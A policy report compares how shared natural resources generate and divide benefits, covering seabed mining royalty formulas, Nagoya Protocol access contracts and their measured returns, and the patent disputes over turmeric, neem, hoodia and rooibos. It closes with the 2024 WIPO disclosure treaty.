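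Sᵢ = √(Pᵢ × ωᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ √(Pⱼ × ωⱼ), with ωᵢ = (Y ÷ Yᵢ)^η

- Sᵢ is the share of the money that goes to country i.
- Pᵢ is the country's share of the combined population of all member states.
- Yᵢ is its gross national income per person, and Y is the average for all members.
- ωᵢ (omega) is its distribution weight, which rises as income per person falls.
- η (eta) measures how strongly the formula favours the poor. The study's main case sets it at 1, so a country with half the average income has a weight of 2. At η = 2 the weight would be 4.
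- Σⱼ means the sum over all members. Dividing by it makes the shares add up to 100 percent.

A country with 25 million people and one-twentieth of the average income, roughly Niger's position, has an income weight of 20. A country with 100 million people and average income has a weight of 1. With population in millions, the square root of 25 × 20 is about 22, and the square root of 100 × 1 is 10. The poorer country therefore gets a little over twice as much money with a quarter of the people.

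Without the square root, the poor country would get five times as much. The root reduces the effect of both poverty and population. If two countries are equally poor and one has 100 times the population, it receives only 10 times the money. This favors small states and disadvantages people in large ones, especially India, which would otherwise receive a large share of the fund. The formula treats the ISA partly as a club of states, each with some claim of its own, and partly as a trustee for individual people. If the common heritage belongs to mankind, as UNCLOS puts it, a villager in India arguably has the same claim as an equally poor one on a Pacific island. But small states also have votes in the ISA, and a formula that gave them almost nothing would be hard to adopt.

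The value of η is also a moral choice. The study estimated it from how states already divide the costs of the United Nations, where richer countries pay more per person. This at least ties the value to something governments have accepted, although how they share costs may not be a good guide to how they should share gains.

In 2025 the economist Dale Squires gave the ISA's Finance Committee another proposal, *Fair, Equitable, Efficient, and Just Sharing of Royalties from Deep-Seabed Mining*. It draws on ideas of equal opportunity and individual responsibility. Its formula uses weights based on income and an index of vulnerability to move some money from richer states to poorer ones. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet consider their effect marginal, and the shares they calculate from the formula support this view. Brazil gets 3.3 percent and Nigeria 2.7 percent, although Nigeria has more people and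 is much poorer. Algeria gets 1.2 percent, almost as much as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has over twice the population and a far lower income. Under the geometric mean, Nigeria would receive more than Brazil, and the Congo much more than Algeria.

### From six mines to one country

Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet used Squires's shares to estimate what each country would receive from six nodule mines in the Pacific, three opening in 2028 and three in 2031. They built on earlier work by Wilde and colleagues and used an older set of rates from the MIT model, with a royalty of 2 percent for five years and 6 percent afterwards. They assumed that the ISA costs $13 million a year to run and spends a quarter of its royalties on compensation. The amounts below are in millions of 2018 dollars per year. A 2018 dollar was worth about $1.28 in 2025.

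| | 2028–30 | 2031–35 | 2036–56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of metal sold | 5,550 | 12,600 | 16,050 |
| Royalties to the ISA | 111 | 504 | 963 |
| ISA running costs | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Compensation | 28 | 126 | 241 |
| Left to share | 70 | 365 | 709 |
| Average African state | 0.34 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Niger | 0.29 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

Once all six mines are running at full capacity, they would sell $16 billion of metal a year. The ISA would take 6 percent, or $963 million, and have $709 million left after its deductions. Niger would get about 0.41 percent of that, or $2.9 million, which is 11 cents per person. In the first few years, Niger would get $288,000 and the average African state $344,000. The Marshall Islands would receive $11,000 in those years, while foreign tuna fleets have paid it about $31 million a year for access to its waters.

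Greenpeace International, which commissioned the study, campaigns for a moratorium on seabed mining, and the study recommends one. The figures don't appear skewed to support that recommendation. Each mine at full production pays about $160 million a year in royalties, or more than $3 billion over twenty years, which is not far from the $3.7 billion in Roth's own results. Several assumptions favour mining. The study assumes six mines, which is a high number when none is operating yet, and a 2028 start, which looks unlikely without a mining code. It also deducts nothing for the Enterprise.

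However, the study leaves out the equalisation measure, which would bring the ISA more money, and uses lower rates than Roth presented in 2023. Even at his highest rate, 9.5 percent, the ISA would have about $1.1 billion to share, and Niger would get $4.6 million, or 17 cents per person.

The study's finding that mining companies would keep 94 to 98 percent of the revenue is misleading on its own. It refers to sales before costs such as ships, fuel and processing, and it follows from a royalty of 2 to 6 percent. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet acknowledge that profits would be lower and that public data don't allow a reliable estimate. In the 2023 results, a similar royalty gave the ISA a quarter of the profit.

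### The case for low rates

The most obvious argument for a low rate is that a high one could keep mines from opening, which would leave no royalties to share. The companies would bear the entire cost of an untested industry, and 82 financial institutions have expressed reservations about investing in it. A contractor also has to pay a royalty in years when it loses money. A high rate would also make an American licence more attractive.

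Opponents answer that if miners can afford only such small payments, the world should ask whether the metal is worth the damage. Some recent studies cast doubt on whether nodule mining would be profitable at present prices, even without a royalty. If the rate were kept low to rescue such projects, the owners of the resource would in effect be subsidizing them, and the 1994 Agreement rules out giving seabed miners an artificial advantage over miners on land.

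Both sides may be overestimating the importance of the rate. Sales of $16 billion a year come to about $2 for each person on earth. Even if the ISA took all of it, the payments would not make anyone noticeably richer. No royalty or formula can fix that, though the small total would matter less if the money went only to the poorest countries. Negotiators of an AI levy could divide the total revenue by the number of people with a claim to it before spending years on a formula.

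### Payments to countries or a common fund

Because the national shares are so small, the ISA is considering whether to pay them out at all. Under the Common Heritage Fund that Cooper outlined for the ISA in 2026, countries would apply for grants instead. The fund would set each country's maximum grant using the geometric mean, adjusted by the UN's Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, which measures a country's exposure to shocks such as storms and price swings. Niger would receive its $2.9 million only if it submitted qualifying projects.

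Cooper would set aside 20 percent for extra grants to projects with exceptional results. Applicants could get up to $15,000 towards preparing a proposal, and the fund would aim to decide within 120 days. A second part of the fund would pay for regional and national centres for marine training and research. The fund could not finance anything that mining contractors already had to provide.

Pooling makes sense for very small amounts. Under the six-mine estimates, Tuvalu would receive about $5,000 a year in 2028–30, a third of the maximum grant for writing an application. Several islands pooling their shares could at least pay for a scientist. A fund can also publish what it financed, whereas money paid into a national treasury is hard to trace.

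One drawback is that a country with a legal claim to a share would have to ask for it and could be turned down. Governments with few trained staff are likely to write weaker proposals, so the countries that UNCLOS singles out for help could use less of their allowance than others. Marine research centres are also not an obvious priority for landlocked Niger. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet argue that training and research are legitimate benefits under UNCLOS, but that the ISA is turning to them because it has too little money to distribute. Their criticism is reasonable, but a modest training programme may still be a better use of $288,000 than a transfer that is absorbed into a national budget.

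Cooper allows for direct payments alongside the fund or instead of it. In July 2026, the Finance Committee discussed both approaches, along with possible conditions on how governments use the money, and chose an earlier set of draft regulations for the fund as the basis for its future work. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), Costa Rica complained that the ISA had shut off discussion of alternatives. Brazil, Argentina, Mexico, Indonesia, Switzerland and the Bahamas joined it in asking the ISA to study all the options and have a sharing mechanism ready before mining begins. Some members also wanted a separate Council agenda item on alternatives, according to the Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 23 July 2026* (2026).

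It is sensible to insist on agreeing on the formula before mining starts, because no government yet knows exactly what it will gain or lose from it. Once the first royalty arrives, each government can calculate how much any proposed change would cost it.

### Payments from the outer continental shelf

UNCLOS contains a second sharing duty, and this time the treaty sets a rate. Some continental shelves extend more than 200 nautical miles from the coast, and during the negotiations many states regarded the shelf beyond that distance as part of the common heritage. Coastal states won the rights to the oil, gas and minerals there. In return, Article 82 requires them to share some of the proceeds.

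A coastal state owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it owes 1 percent of the value or volume of production, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7 percent in the twelfth year, where it stays. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral is exempt. For an oil field producing $2 billion a year, the annual payment would start at $20 million and rise to $140 million, nearly as much as a nodule mine would pay at full production in the six-mine estimates.

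The money goes through the ISA to the members of UNCLOS, with special regard for the least developed and landlocked countries. Technical Study 31 accounts for this by raising η in its formula from 1 to 1.1 for low-income landlocked states. For a country with one-twentieth of the average income, this increases the weight from 20 to about 27. The ISA would have to keep this money in a separate account, since the two duties may have different beneficiaries. Lawyers have debated whether the ISA must pass the money on immediately. An earlier ISA study concluded that the words "through the Authority" would allow the ISA to manage the payments in a fund.

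There is no sign that any state has made a payment under Article 82. In July 2025 the ISA's Assembly was still asking whether and how a fund could handle such payments, and the Finance Committee's review of the ISA's funds a year later mentions no balance from them.

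## Sharing by individual contract: the Nagoya Protocol's procedure, costs and measured returns

Under the Nagoya Protocol, the 2010 addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity, each user of a genetic resource agrees a price with each provider, whereas the seabed authority's members are negotiating one set of rates for every miner. The Protocol sets no rates, but it governs how users and providers reach their agreement and how other countries check it. It has been in force since 2014 and has 142 members. In 2026 most of them reported for the first time on what they had received, and the total was a little over $50 million.

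### One transaction, from Cameroon to Germany

Suppose a German cosmetics company wants to develop a skin cream from a root that grows in Cameroon. It first checks the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House, a website where each member is supposed to list its rules and its competent national authority, the office that can grant access.

The company first needs prior informed consent. According to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), Cameroon's authority grants this for one year, during which the company can negotiate with whoever provides the root. The two sides then settle the mutually agreed terms, a contract that in Cameroon must state how the company will use the resource sustainably and share the benefits. In one Ethiopian agreement, the user agreed to pay $50,000 up front, $2,000 a year and 3.5 percent of net profits,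 so a product that made $1 million a year in profit would bring Ethiopia $37,000 a year.

Once the company has the consent and the contract, it can apply for a permit. Cameroon then posts a copy of the permit in the Clearing-House. Plant Success' *Certificate of Compliance with the Nagoya Protocol Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that publication turns the permit into an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. The company can show this certificate to officials in other countries as proof that it obtained the root legally.

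The remaining checks happen in Germany. The EU's Regulation 511/2014 requires users to exercise "due diligence" by finding out whether the material's collector followed the provider country's rules and whether users are sharing the benefits on agreed terms. They declare at two checkpoints that they have done this, first when they carry out research in the EU and again at the final stage of developing a product. They can file both declarations on the EU's DECLARE website. The German authority can then publish a checkpoint communiqué, a notice alerting Cameroon that someone in Germany is using its root.

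However, Germany does not collect the money owed to Cameroon. If the company sells the cream and stops paying, Cameroon has to enforce the contract itself. The EU system is therefore much better at catching a company that has no papers than one that has papers but understates its profits.

The access procedure varies from country to country. In Malta the permit is a contract. Peru issues two documents, and Palau requires every agreement to cover 14 specified subjects. Malaysia has a national law plus separate state laws in Sabah and Sarawak. Twenty-one countries require no consent. Only 30 of the 142 members have published their procedure in the Clearing-House, so a company often has to learn the steps by writing to officials.

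### Certificates and checks

The Clearing-House held 146 certificates in February 2018. By March 2026 it held 6,311, according to figures from India's environment ministry reported by ThePrint. India had issued 3,561 of them, followed by France with 964, Spain with 320, Argentina with 257, Panama with 156 and Kenya with 144. Only 34 countries had issued any. France and Spain are rich countries with large research industries, so not all the certificates cover material moving from poor countries to rich ones.

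These numbers leave out much of the access that countries have granted. Members told the CBD Secretariat that they had issued about 24,000 permits, although some were ordinary export permits with no benefit-sharing contract. Forty-one countries still have permits to publish. Even a published certificate can omit something as important as the recipient's name. *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol in Livestock Sector*, a review of how the rules affect animal breeding and research, describes a Kenyan certificate for blood and feathers from 600 vulturine guineafowl that keeps the name confidential.

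A certificate is also weak evidence of commercial use, because most permits are for non-commercial research. Of the 64 countries that have issued permits, only 17 reported issuing both commercial and non-commercial ones.

On the user side, 65 members have at least one checkpoint. They include almost all members of the mainly Western European group, but only about a third of those in Africa and a quarter of those in Asia and the Pacific. Many of these checkpoints do little in practice. Checkpoints in 33 countries have received information from users, and 15 countries have published communiqués, 371 in all.

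Penalties are rare. Germany has imposed fines in two cases, and in several others it let users supply the missing documents afterwards. Some German cases failed because officials in the provider country never answered when Germany asked whether their country's law applied. Britain has sent 12 advisory letters.

### What countries have received

Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), lawyers at Covington & Burling, tallied the payments recorded in all 103 national reports available by mid-2026. They counted about $50 million for genetic resources and another $4 million for traditional knowledge about them. Five countries account for 92 percent of the money.

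| Country | Reported receipts | Reporting period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | About 8 years | Just over $4 million |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | About 7 years | $740,000 |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | Nearly 8 years | $600,000 |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | About 7 years | $340,000 |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | About 25 years | $80,000 |

Of the 65 reporting countries that have access laws, 22 had received money. Their combined receipts averaged $6.2 million a year, a tiny fraction of what INBio's leaders once hoped Costa Rica alone would earn.

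The CBD Secretariat estimated a total of $53 million from 23 countries. The agreement between the two totals is weak confirmation of either, because both rest mainly on the same government reports. Some governments gave different figures in two reports for the same treaty system, and others used different currencies, periods or definitions, so the secretariat averaged the lowest and highest plausible readings. Brazil's figure covers 25 years, starting long before the Protocol existed, so part of its small total may be unrelated to the Protocol.

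Some money is missing from both counts. South Korea withholds its figures to protect trade secrets. South Africa left out companies' direct payments to the people who harvest the plants, which may matter more to those people than anything the government receives. Five countries said they had received money but gave no usable amount. The true total is probably higher than $54 million, but the missing payments would have to be enormous to bring it close to what provider countries once expected.

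Most of the contracts that have paid out have produced early payments, and less has come from sales. Twenty-two countries received access fees or up-front payments, 17 received research funding, and 12 received milestone payments, royalties or licence fees. One would expect this pattern if few products had reached the market.

The money is also divided among many recipients. India reported that payments had benefited 10,414 local biodiversity committees and more than 210 individuals. If India had passed on all the money to the committees, each would have received an average of about $3,300 over eight years.

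### Training, data and joint research

Fifty-nine countries reported receiving non-monetary benefits, more than twice as many as reported receiving money. The most common were research results (56 countries), scientific collaboration and joint publications (51), and training (47). Technology transfer was less common (32).

Some non-monetary benefits are substantial. Malawian researchers learned genomic analysis in partner laboratories abroad, and foreign institutions paid for doctoral students' tuition, research costs and laptops. Since 2020 Costa Rica has received 99 final research reports and 33 scientific papers. But a report in a ministry's files counts as a benefit just as a doctorate does. Many governments told the secretariat that people undervalue non-monetary benefits. That may be true, but the governments would have a stronger case if they had recorded what they received.

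*A new indicator for the Kunming–Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* describes a way to trace these benefits without relying on governments. The method searches a database of biomedical and life-science papers for access-permit codes, since a paper that cites a permit shows that somebody used the material and published the result. Searching for national permit codes raised the number of records about tenfold, to 560 by August 2024. The method misses any project whose authors did not cite their permit, and it can't detect benefits such as training or equipment. Still, it gives provider countries evidence that they didn't have to collect themselves.

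### What the contracts cost

The best-known cost figures come from Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers who advise the companies. They write that a large company can spend from several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year complying with access laws, and that a few spend more than $10 million. If so, one company can spend more on compliance in a year than the 22 countries receive in total.

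These figures come from the firm's own practice and are not based on a sample or published accounts. The firm earns fees from compliance work, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of the pooled fund that the article presents as a better alternative. Companies that hire specialist lawyers probably also have unusually complicated business. But even if the typical cost were a tenth of what the article describes, the user would often spend more on arranging and monitoring a contract like Ethiopia's than the provider received from it.

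Governments have costs too. Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration between 2020 and May 2025. Van Vooren and Gevrenova calculate that this is 16 percent of the $2.0 million in income that Brazil reported. But the income covers 25 years and the costs only about five, so the share for those five years could be considerably higher. The costs also exclude the work of officials who review applications and enforce the law.

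Delay is harder to measure. Governments acknowledged in their reports that users struggle with outdated information and slow or unclear replies. In the study that searched for permit codes, researchers emailed 178 national contact points to ask for their codes, offering to share whatever they found, and only 10 countries replied. This is an imperfect test of delay, since an application for a permit would presumably get more attention than a request for a list. But a scientist who has to write to an office to learn the rules cannot start until someone answers, and a company with a choice of suppliers may go elsewhere.

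Academic researchers face the same steps with less help. *Responsible Research and Innovation Framework, the Nagoya Protocol* includes a 64-question survey of a European network of marine biotechnology researchers. Forty-two of the network's 130 members replied, from 19 countries, and 71 percent of them worked at universities. About 64 percent of the collections they handled were for taxonomy (identifying and classifying species), which rarely produces anything to sell. The survey gives a fair picture of who has to deal with the Protocol, but it was voluntary and too small to establish how often the Protocol delays research.

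Old samples are particularly difficult for microbe collections. According to *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol within the Collection of Institut Pasteur*, tracing their origins can be overwhelming, and each country's rules may differ.

The claim that the Protocol leads scientists to abandon projects rests mostly on argument. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* warns that negotiating terms for samples of foot-and-mouth virus can take a long time for projects that may yield little. Foreign scientists may then avoid working with the countries that have the virus, and researchers in those countries would lose partners. This loss is plausible but very hard to count, because a project that nobody starts needs no permit and so would never appear in a national report.

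In some countries, users have tried to comply but found no way to do so. Côte d'Ivoire received requests to legalise past access, mainly from collections that keep material outside its natural habitat, but had no law under which it could process them.

### Why so little money has come in

Van Vooren and Gevrenova blame the design of the system. In their experience, companies want to comply, but paperwork uses up money that could have gone to conservation. High prices may also deter users. Peru charges 15 percent of net sales for the use of traditional knowledge, three times the royalty that Merck reportedly promised in Costa Rica. Peru told the secretariat that users find this rate too high, which may help explain why the country has had difficulty reaching agreements.

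Many provider countries suspect that users take material abroad and never report what they do with it. Weak checkpoints make this plausible. Low numbers of reported violations don't disprove it, because a country that collects no declarations will find few false ones. Britain's results are more informative because it used an automated tool to screen 62,973 research projects for ones that might fall under the rules. It sent 12 advisory letters, which is little sign of large-scale evasion. However, the tool screened research projects rather than products, which is where the money is made.

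Restrictive access rules and weak checks in user countries reinforce each other. Countries worried about misuse abroad tend to adopt more cautious access rules and build their own monitoring systems, according to the secretariat's main findings, which the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity reproduced in an August 2026 statement to the Protocol's review. Honest companies then face a slower procedure because user countries failed to check dishonest ones. The Protocol was supposed to fix both problems, which are older than it is. *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol*, from Germany's nature conservation agency (BfN), attributes earlier failures partly to restrictive providers and partly to missing checks in user countries.

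Defenders of the system also say it needs more time, because royalties are slow to arrive and many countries adopted their laws recently. The secretariat expects benefits to spread as members gain experience.

Costa Rica is the best place to test this, since it has been selling access for 35 years. It reports that its 1990s contracts, which focused on drug companies, did not produce significant benefits because of the nature of that industry. Over the last decade it has worked with makers of cosmetics, herbal medicines and food supplements, whose products reach the market sooner. Waiting alone did not bring in drug royalties, but choosing industries with quicker products seems to have helped.

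Costa Rica's receipts also suggest a rough limit on what better administration could achieve. If all 65 countries with access laws earned as much as Costa Rica, the total would be about $48 million a year, nearly eight times the present amount but still less than $1 million per country. On this evidence, red tape and weak checks both reduce the returns, but they are low mainly because few users need a particular country's material, which also kept INBio's samples cheap.

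### Exempting non-commercial research

Most permits are for research that earns nothing, so some countries want to stop requiring permits for such research. A bill in Costa Rica would require prior informed consent only for commercial access. Malaysia already lets researchers replace the full benefit-sharing agreement with a sworn declaration that they have no commercial purpose, and it exempts staff and students at its public universities from permits. Researchers in Uruguay's national research system file an online form with a sworn annual statement and pay no access fee.

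The savings could be large. Officials would have more time for the few applications that might bring in money, and a botanist would no longer need a contract suited to a drug company.

The risk is that research done under the exemption later becomes commercial. A university team might sign the declaration in good faith, collect a plant, find that an extract kills a fungus, and then license the discovery to a company that never dealt with the provider country. The Protocol doesn't require members to regulate transfers to third parties, and if the team publishes the plant's genetic sequence, a company may not need the sample. Several governments told the secretariat that they don't know how to handle such cases.

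Registration is a better compromise than a full exemption with no record, which would leave the provider country unable to prove where the material came from. The researcher would get immediate access by filing a short form, which would require a new agreement before any commercial use or transfer. Spain has a similar procedure for health emergencies. A user gets the material at once but has to negotiate terms after six months, and must hand over the net profits from the provisional period if it doesn't. Spain has used the procedure once, so nobody knows how well it would work for thousands of researchers, but the threat of losing the profits gives users a reason to negotiate.

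### Finding where a contract system has failed

Total returns of zero could mean that nobody applied, nobody paid or no product succeeded. An official can find out which by counting what happens at each stage.

If many users enquire but few apply, or commercial applications fall while research applications hold steady, the likely causes are price and delay. The official can check by asking the users who withdrew, who will usually be more candid than those still negotiating. If there are many contracts but no user country sends a notice about them, the problem is probably in the user countries. If notices arrive but the projects they describe repeatedly end without a product, the procedure is working and the resource is worth less than the government hoped.

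Wherever the system stalls, it is a warning sign if a typical contract costs more to negotiate and monitor than it pays. Tougher checks or friendlier officials won't fix that, and both sides would be better off with a standard fee. A government licensing hospital records to AI developers could compare the costs and payments after its first few contracts. The balance would be worse for the developer, which might have to negotiate separately with fifty countries to get the records it needs.

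## Proving where a resource came from: neem, turmeric, hoodia and the 2024 patent disclosure treaty

A country or community can claim a share of the gains from a plant only if it knows someone is using the plant, or its own knowledge of the plant. Patents help because an inventor who wants exclusive rights has to publish the invention. An Indian government body and a group of campaigners challenged patents on turmeric and neem in the 1990s and got them cancelled. The San people of southern Africa instead negotiated a share of the income from a patent on hoodia. In 2024 states adopted a treaty that would make patent applicants disclose where their material came from.

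### Turmeric: cancelling a patent with old texts

In March 1995 two researchers at the University of Mississippi Medical Center received a US patent on giving turmeric powder to patients to heal wounds. Indians had used turmeric this way for centuries. An invention must be new and not obvious for its patent to be valid, so challengers can attack a patent with "prior art", evidence that people already knew about the invention.

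India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, a government body, asked the US patent office to re-examine the turmeric patent on 28 October 1996. *A Case Study of Turmeric and Neem Patent Revocation and Thereafter* reports that the council submitted 32 references, some in Sanskrit, Urdu and Hindi. The office rejected all the claims. The inventors replied that a powder might not work the same way as the paste in the older texts, but the office considered the two equivalent. The inventors then narrowed the patent to surgical wounds that fail to heal, and the office rejected that too. A Minneapolis law firm helped block the patent, according to MPR News' *Mpls law firm blocked turmeric patent, curried favor in India* (2007).

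The council announced its victory after a ruling on 13 August 1997, in a statement Rediff published as *Why CSIR won the battle of Haldi*. The patent's formal cancellation followed in April 1998. The challenge reportedly cost 500,000 rupees, about $14,000 at the time.

That figure comes from Down To Earth's *Knowledge without power* (1997), which is sceptical about the victory. It describes the patent as the simplest of twelve US patents involving turmeric. The others covered mixtures or processes that old medical texts would not have defeated, such as a food colouring that General Foods made by reacting a turmeric extract with metal ions. Down To Earth also attributes the win to a 1953 article in the *Journal of the Indian Medical Association*. US law at the time counted foreign knowledge against a patent only if it appeared in a patent or a printed publication, so a village healer's testimony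 would not have helped. Congress removed that restriction in 2011.

The inventors' application mentioned that people in India used turmeric for sprains and inflammation, and it cited a report of villagers treating scabies with neem and turmeric. The office granted the patent anyway. Naming India as the origin would therefore have added little to what the examiner already knew, and it would not have supplied the missing document on wounds.

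### Neem: ten years of proceedings

In 1990 the American company W.R. Grace and the US Department of Agriculture applied for a European patent on a method of controlling plant fungi with oil from the seeds of the neem tree, native to the Indian subcontinent. The European Patent Office granted it in September 1994. Magda Aelvoet, who led the Greens in the European Parliament, challenged it in June 1995 together with the international federation of organic farming movements and a research foundation represented by the Indian campaigner Vandana Shiva. They argued that Indian farmers had long used neem against fungi, so the method was neither new nor inventive. They also called the patent immoral because it took knowledge that belonged to others.

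At a hearing in Munich in May 2000, the Indian businessman Abhay Phadke testified that he had tested a neem extract with farmers in western India in 1985 and 1986. The panel believed him and ruled that the patented method was not new. The patent's owners then offered to limit their claim to a mixture with exactly 0.25 percent neem oil, because Phadke's first trials had used 0.4 to 0.8 percent. The panel considered a weaker mixture an obvious way to save money and revoked the whole patent. It rejected the moral argument because European patent law treats traditional knowledge as a question of whether an invention is new.

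The owners appealed, objecting that Phadke was recalling quantities from more than ten years earlier without producing his laboratory notebooks, and that he had not named a single farmer. The European Patent Office's appeal board upheld the revocation on 8 March 2005 without deciding whether his account was proven. Its decision, *T 0416/01* (2005), relied on a 1981 journal article reporting that extracted neem oil stopped the spores of a mildew from developing. The article did not name the solvent or mention the soapy additive in the patent, but the board thought any competent chemist would have tried both. U. P. Singh, an Indian plant pathologist, co-wrote the article. He had waited outside the hearing room for a day and a half in 2000 to testify, but the panel never called him.

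Bullard (2005), in *Freeing the Free Tree*, celebrated the result as a victory won through affidavits and testimony. Bullard had represented the organic farming federation in the case and wrote before the board published its reasons. The final decision supports a narrower conclusion because the decisive evidence was a scientific article, much as in the turmeric case. Even Phadke's evidence concerned a company's recent field trials, which are much easier to date than a custom farmers have followed for centuries.

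The Dutch development organisation Hivos and the Greens paid most of the legal costs, though Bullard gives no total. Indian farmers received no money, because a successful opponent of a patent has no claim on what the patent's owner earned. Bullard argues that Grace had bought so much neem seed in India that poor people could no longer afford it. If so, revoking the patent could not have solved the problem, because a European patent gave Grace no rights in India and anyone could still buy the seed.

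Indian institutions could lose under the same rules. In *T 0096/06* (2008), the European Patent Office's board revoked the Indian research council's own neem patent for lack of an inventive step, after a challenge by the company Trifolio-M.

### India's database of traditional knowledge

The turmeric case persuaded the Indian council that it needed to reach examiners before they granted a patent. R. A. Mashelkar, its director general, wanted a bridge between "an old Sanskrit Shloka [verse] and the computer screen of a patent examiner" in Washington. The result was the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library. Its staff translate remedies from published texts of Ayurveda and other Indian medical traditions into English and four other languages, and index them by the categories that patent offices use. Several patent offices, including the European one, can search it under agreements that limit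 how they use the contents.

If a company applies to patent a turmeric paste for burns, an examiner who finds the same remedy in the library can refuse the application at once. India pays only for the library's upkeep, and nobody has to find the patent after it is granted or pay for ten years of hearings.

The library can block a claim only if an old text describes the invention or makes it obvious. It would not have stopped the General Foods colouring, and it does not help a community whose healers pass on their knowledge by word of mouth. Writing that knowledge down could hurt the community by giving companies ideas to improve on. India largely avoided this risk by using books that were already public.

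The library also brings in no income. If the examiner refuses to patent the burn paste, the company and its competitors can still sell it without owing India anything.

### Hoodia: a share of a product that failed

The San chewed hoodia, a succulent of the South African and Namibian deserts, to hold off hunger and thirst. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research patented the extraction of the plant's active ingredients and licensed the British company Phytopharm to develop an appetite suppressant. Phytopharm worked with Pfizer and later with Unilever.

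The San learned of the patent only in 2001. GRAIN's *Hot air over Hoodia* reports that the council had told Phytopharm that the San, who numbered about 100,000, "no longer existed". Press coverage and political pressure then led the council to negotiate. It acknowledged the San's contribution in February 2002 and signed a benefit-sharing agreement in March 2003. *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing*, a case study by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reports that the San would get 8 percent of the milestone payments and 6 percent of the royalties that the council received.

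Those percentages applied to the council's income, which was a small part of sales. If a hoodia drink had brought in $100 million and the council had earned a 5 percent royalty, the council would have received $5 million and the San $300,000. Public Eye's *The SAN CSIR ABS Agreement* puts the San's likely share at between 0.03 and 1.2 percent of net sales. In return, the San agreed not to contest the patent, claim part-ownership of it or make a competing deal with anyone else.

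A trust for the San began receiving money in 2005, according to UCT News' *EEU expertise for touchstone project*. Pfizer had already given up on hoodia by then. Unilever gave up on it in December 2008 (Jeremy, 2008, *Unilever gives up on hoodia, but Phytopharm remains optimistic*), after its trials found adverse effects. *San people's cactus drug dropped by Phytopharm* reports that by the time Phytopharm dropped the drug too, the San had received 500,000 rand (about $73,000) since 2003, which works out to about 73 cents per person.

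Their lawyer, Roger Chennells, said the San were happy with the arrangement. It had established that they were owed something, and the contract had not caused the drug to fail. But the San bargained only after the council had licensed the patent, so they could negotiate their share of the council's income but not what Phytopharm paid.

The publicity also created a second market, for raw hoodia. A CBD case study describes how this trade grew alongside the patented product and took advantage of the San's use of the plant. The San later made a separate agreement with commercial growers for a share of the raw hoodia sales.

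### Rooibos: a levy on the whole industry

The San did better from rooibos, a South African shrub that companies were already selling around the world as tea. They and the Khoi, another indigenous people of the region, argued that the industry had grown out of their knowledge. The tea companies resisted for years. A 2014 study for the South African government could not establish exactly who had taught whom, but it found no evidence to contradict the claim.

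In 2019 the industry agreed to a levy of 1.5 percent of the farm-gate price, which is what a farmer gets for the harvested crop. Processors pay the levy on top of that price, and San and Khoi trusts divide the money equally. The first payout, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand (roughly $700,000), more than twenty times the amount in rand that the San had received from hoodia.

Part of the difference is luck, because tea was already selling and the hoodia drug never did. But the levy is also more practical, because every processor pays and nobody has to find a patent or prove which company used which piece of knowledge. Its weakness is that it depends on the price of the leaf, so the communities get the same amount for a kilogram of rooibos whether it goes into tea bags or expensive skin cream.

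### The 2024 treaty, clause by clause

In 1999, Colombia proposed requiring patent applicants to disclose where the genetic material used in their inventions came from. Members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted a treaty on such disclosure on 24 May 2024.

The duty to disclose applies when an invention is "based on" a genetic resource or on traditional knowledge about one. Under Article 2, the resource or knowledge must have been necessary for the invention, and the invention must depend on the resource's specific properties or on the knowledge. Hoodia's appetite suppressant would meet both conditions, while a microscope that its inventor happened to test on a hoodia stem would meet neither.

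Article 3 then asks for as much as the applicant knows:

| What the applicant knows | What the application must contain |
|---|---|
| The country the material comes from | That country, or if there are several, the one where the applicant actually obtained it |
| Only who supplied the material | The supplier, such as a gene bank or research centre |
| Who provided the traditional knowledge | The indigenous people or local community |
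| Only where they found the knowledge | The source, such as a journal or database |
| None of these | A declaration to that effect, true to the best of the applicant's knowledge |

The last row makes the duty workable for old collections, whose labels may give no origin, but it also gives a careless company an incentive not to ask where its material came from. The treaty bars members from requiring their patent offices to verify disclosures, so a false statement may come to light only if someone else investigates. Article 3 also does not require evidence of consent or a benefit-sharing contract, so the hoodia applicants could have complied by naming South Africa and the San without having spoken to any San.

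Article 5 requires members to have "appropriate, effective and proportionate" measures against applicants who don't disclose. Members must normally let an applicant correct the omission first, but can refuse in cases of fraud. A member may not revoke a granted patent or make it unenforceable solely because the applicant failed to disclose, unless there was fraudulent intent. In that case, national law can provide penalties after the grant.

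This protection addresses companies' reasonable fear of losing the patent on an expensive drug because of a missing line on a form. Revocation could also hurt the provider, since competitors would copy the drug, leaving less income to share. But fraud is hard to prove, especially when the applicant can plead ignorance, so a company that stays silent until its patent is granted risks little more than whatever fine its government sets.

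The treaty doesn't apply to applications filed before it takes effect in a country. It encourages databases like India's but doesn't require them. Four years after it enters into force, members must review whether to extend it to derivatives (such as compounds taken from a plant) and to other new technologies. Researchers loaded more and more genetic sequences into databases during the 25 years of talks on the treaty. But the treaty defines genetic resources as *material*, so a company that works from a sequence alone could argue that it used no genetic resources.

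### Who has joined

The treaty needs 15 parties to take effect and had four by August 2026. Overheid.nl's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists Malawi (December 2024), Uganda (July 2025), Albania (March 2026) and Peru (July 2026). At that pace, about one every six months since adoption, the fifteenth would join around 2032.

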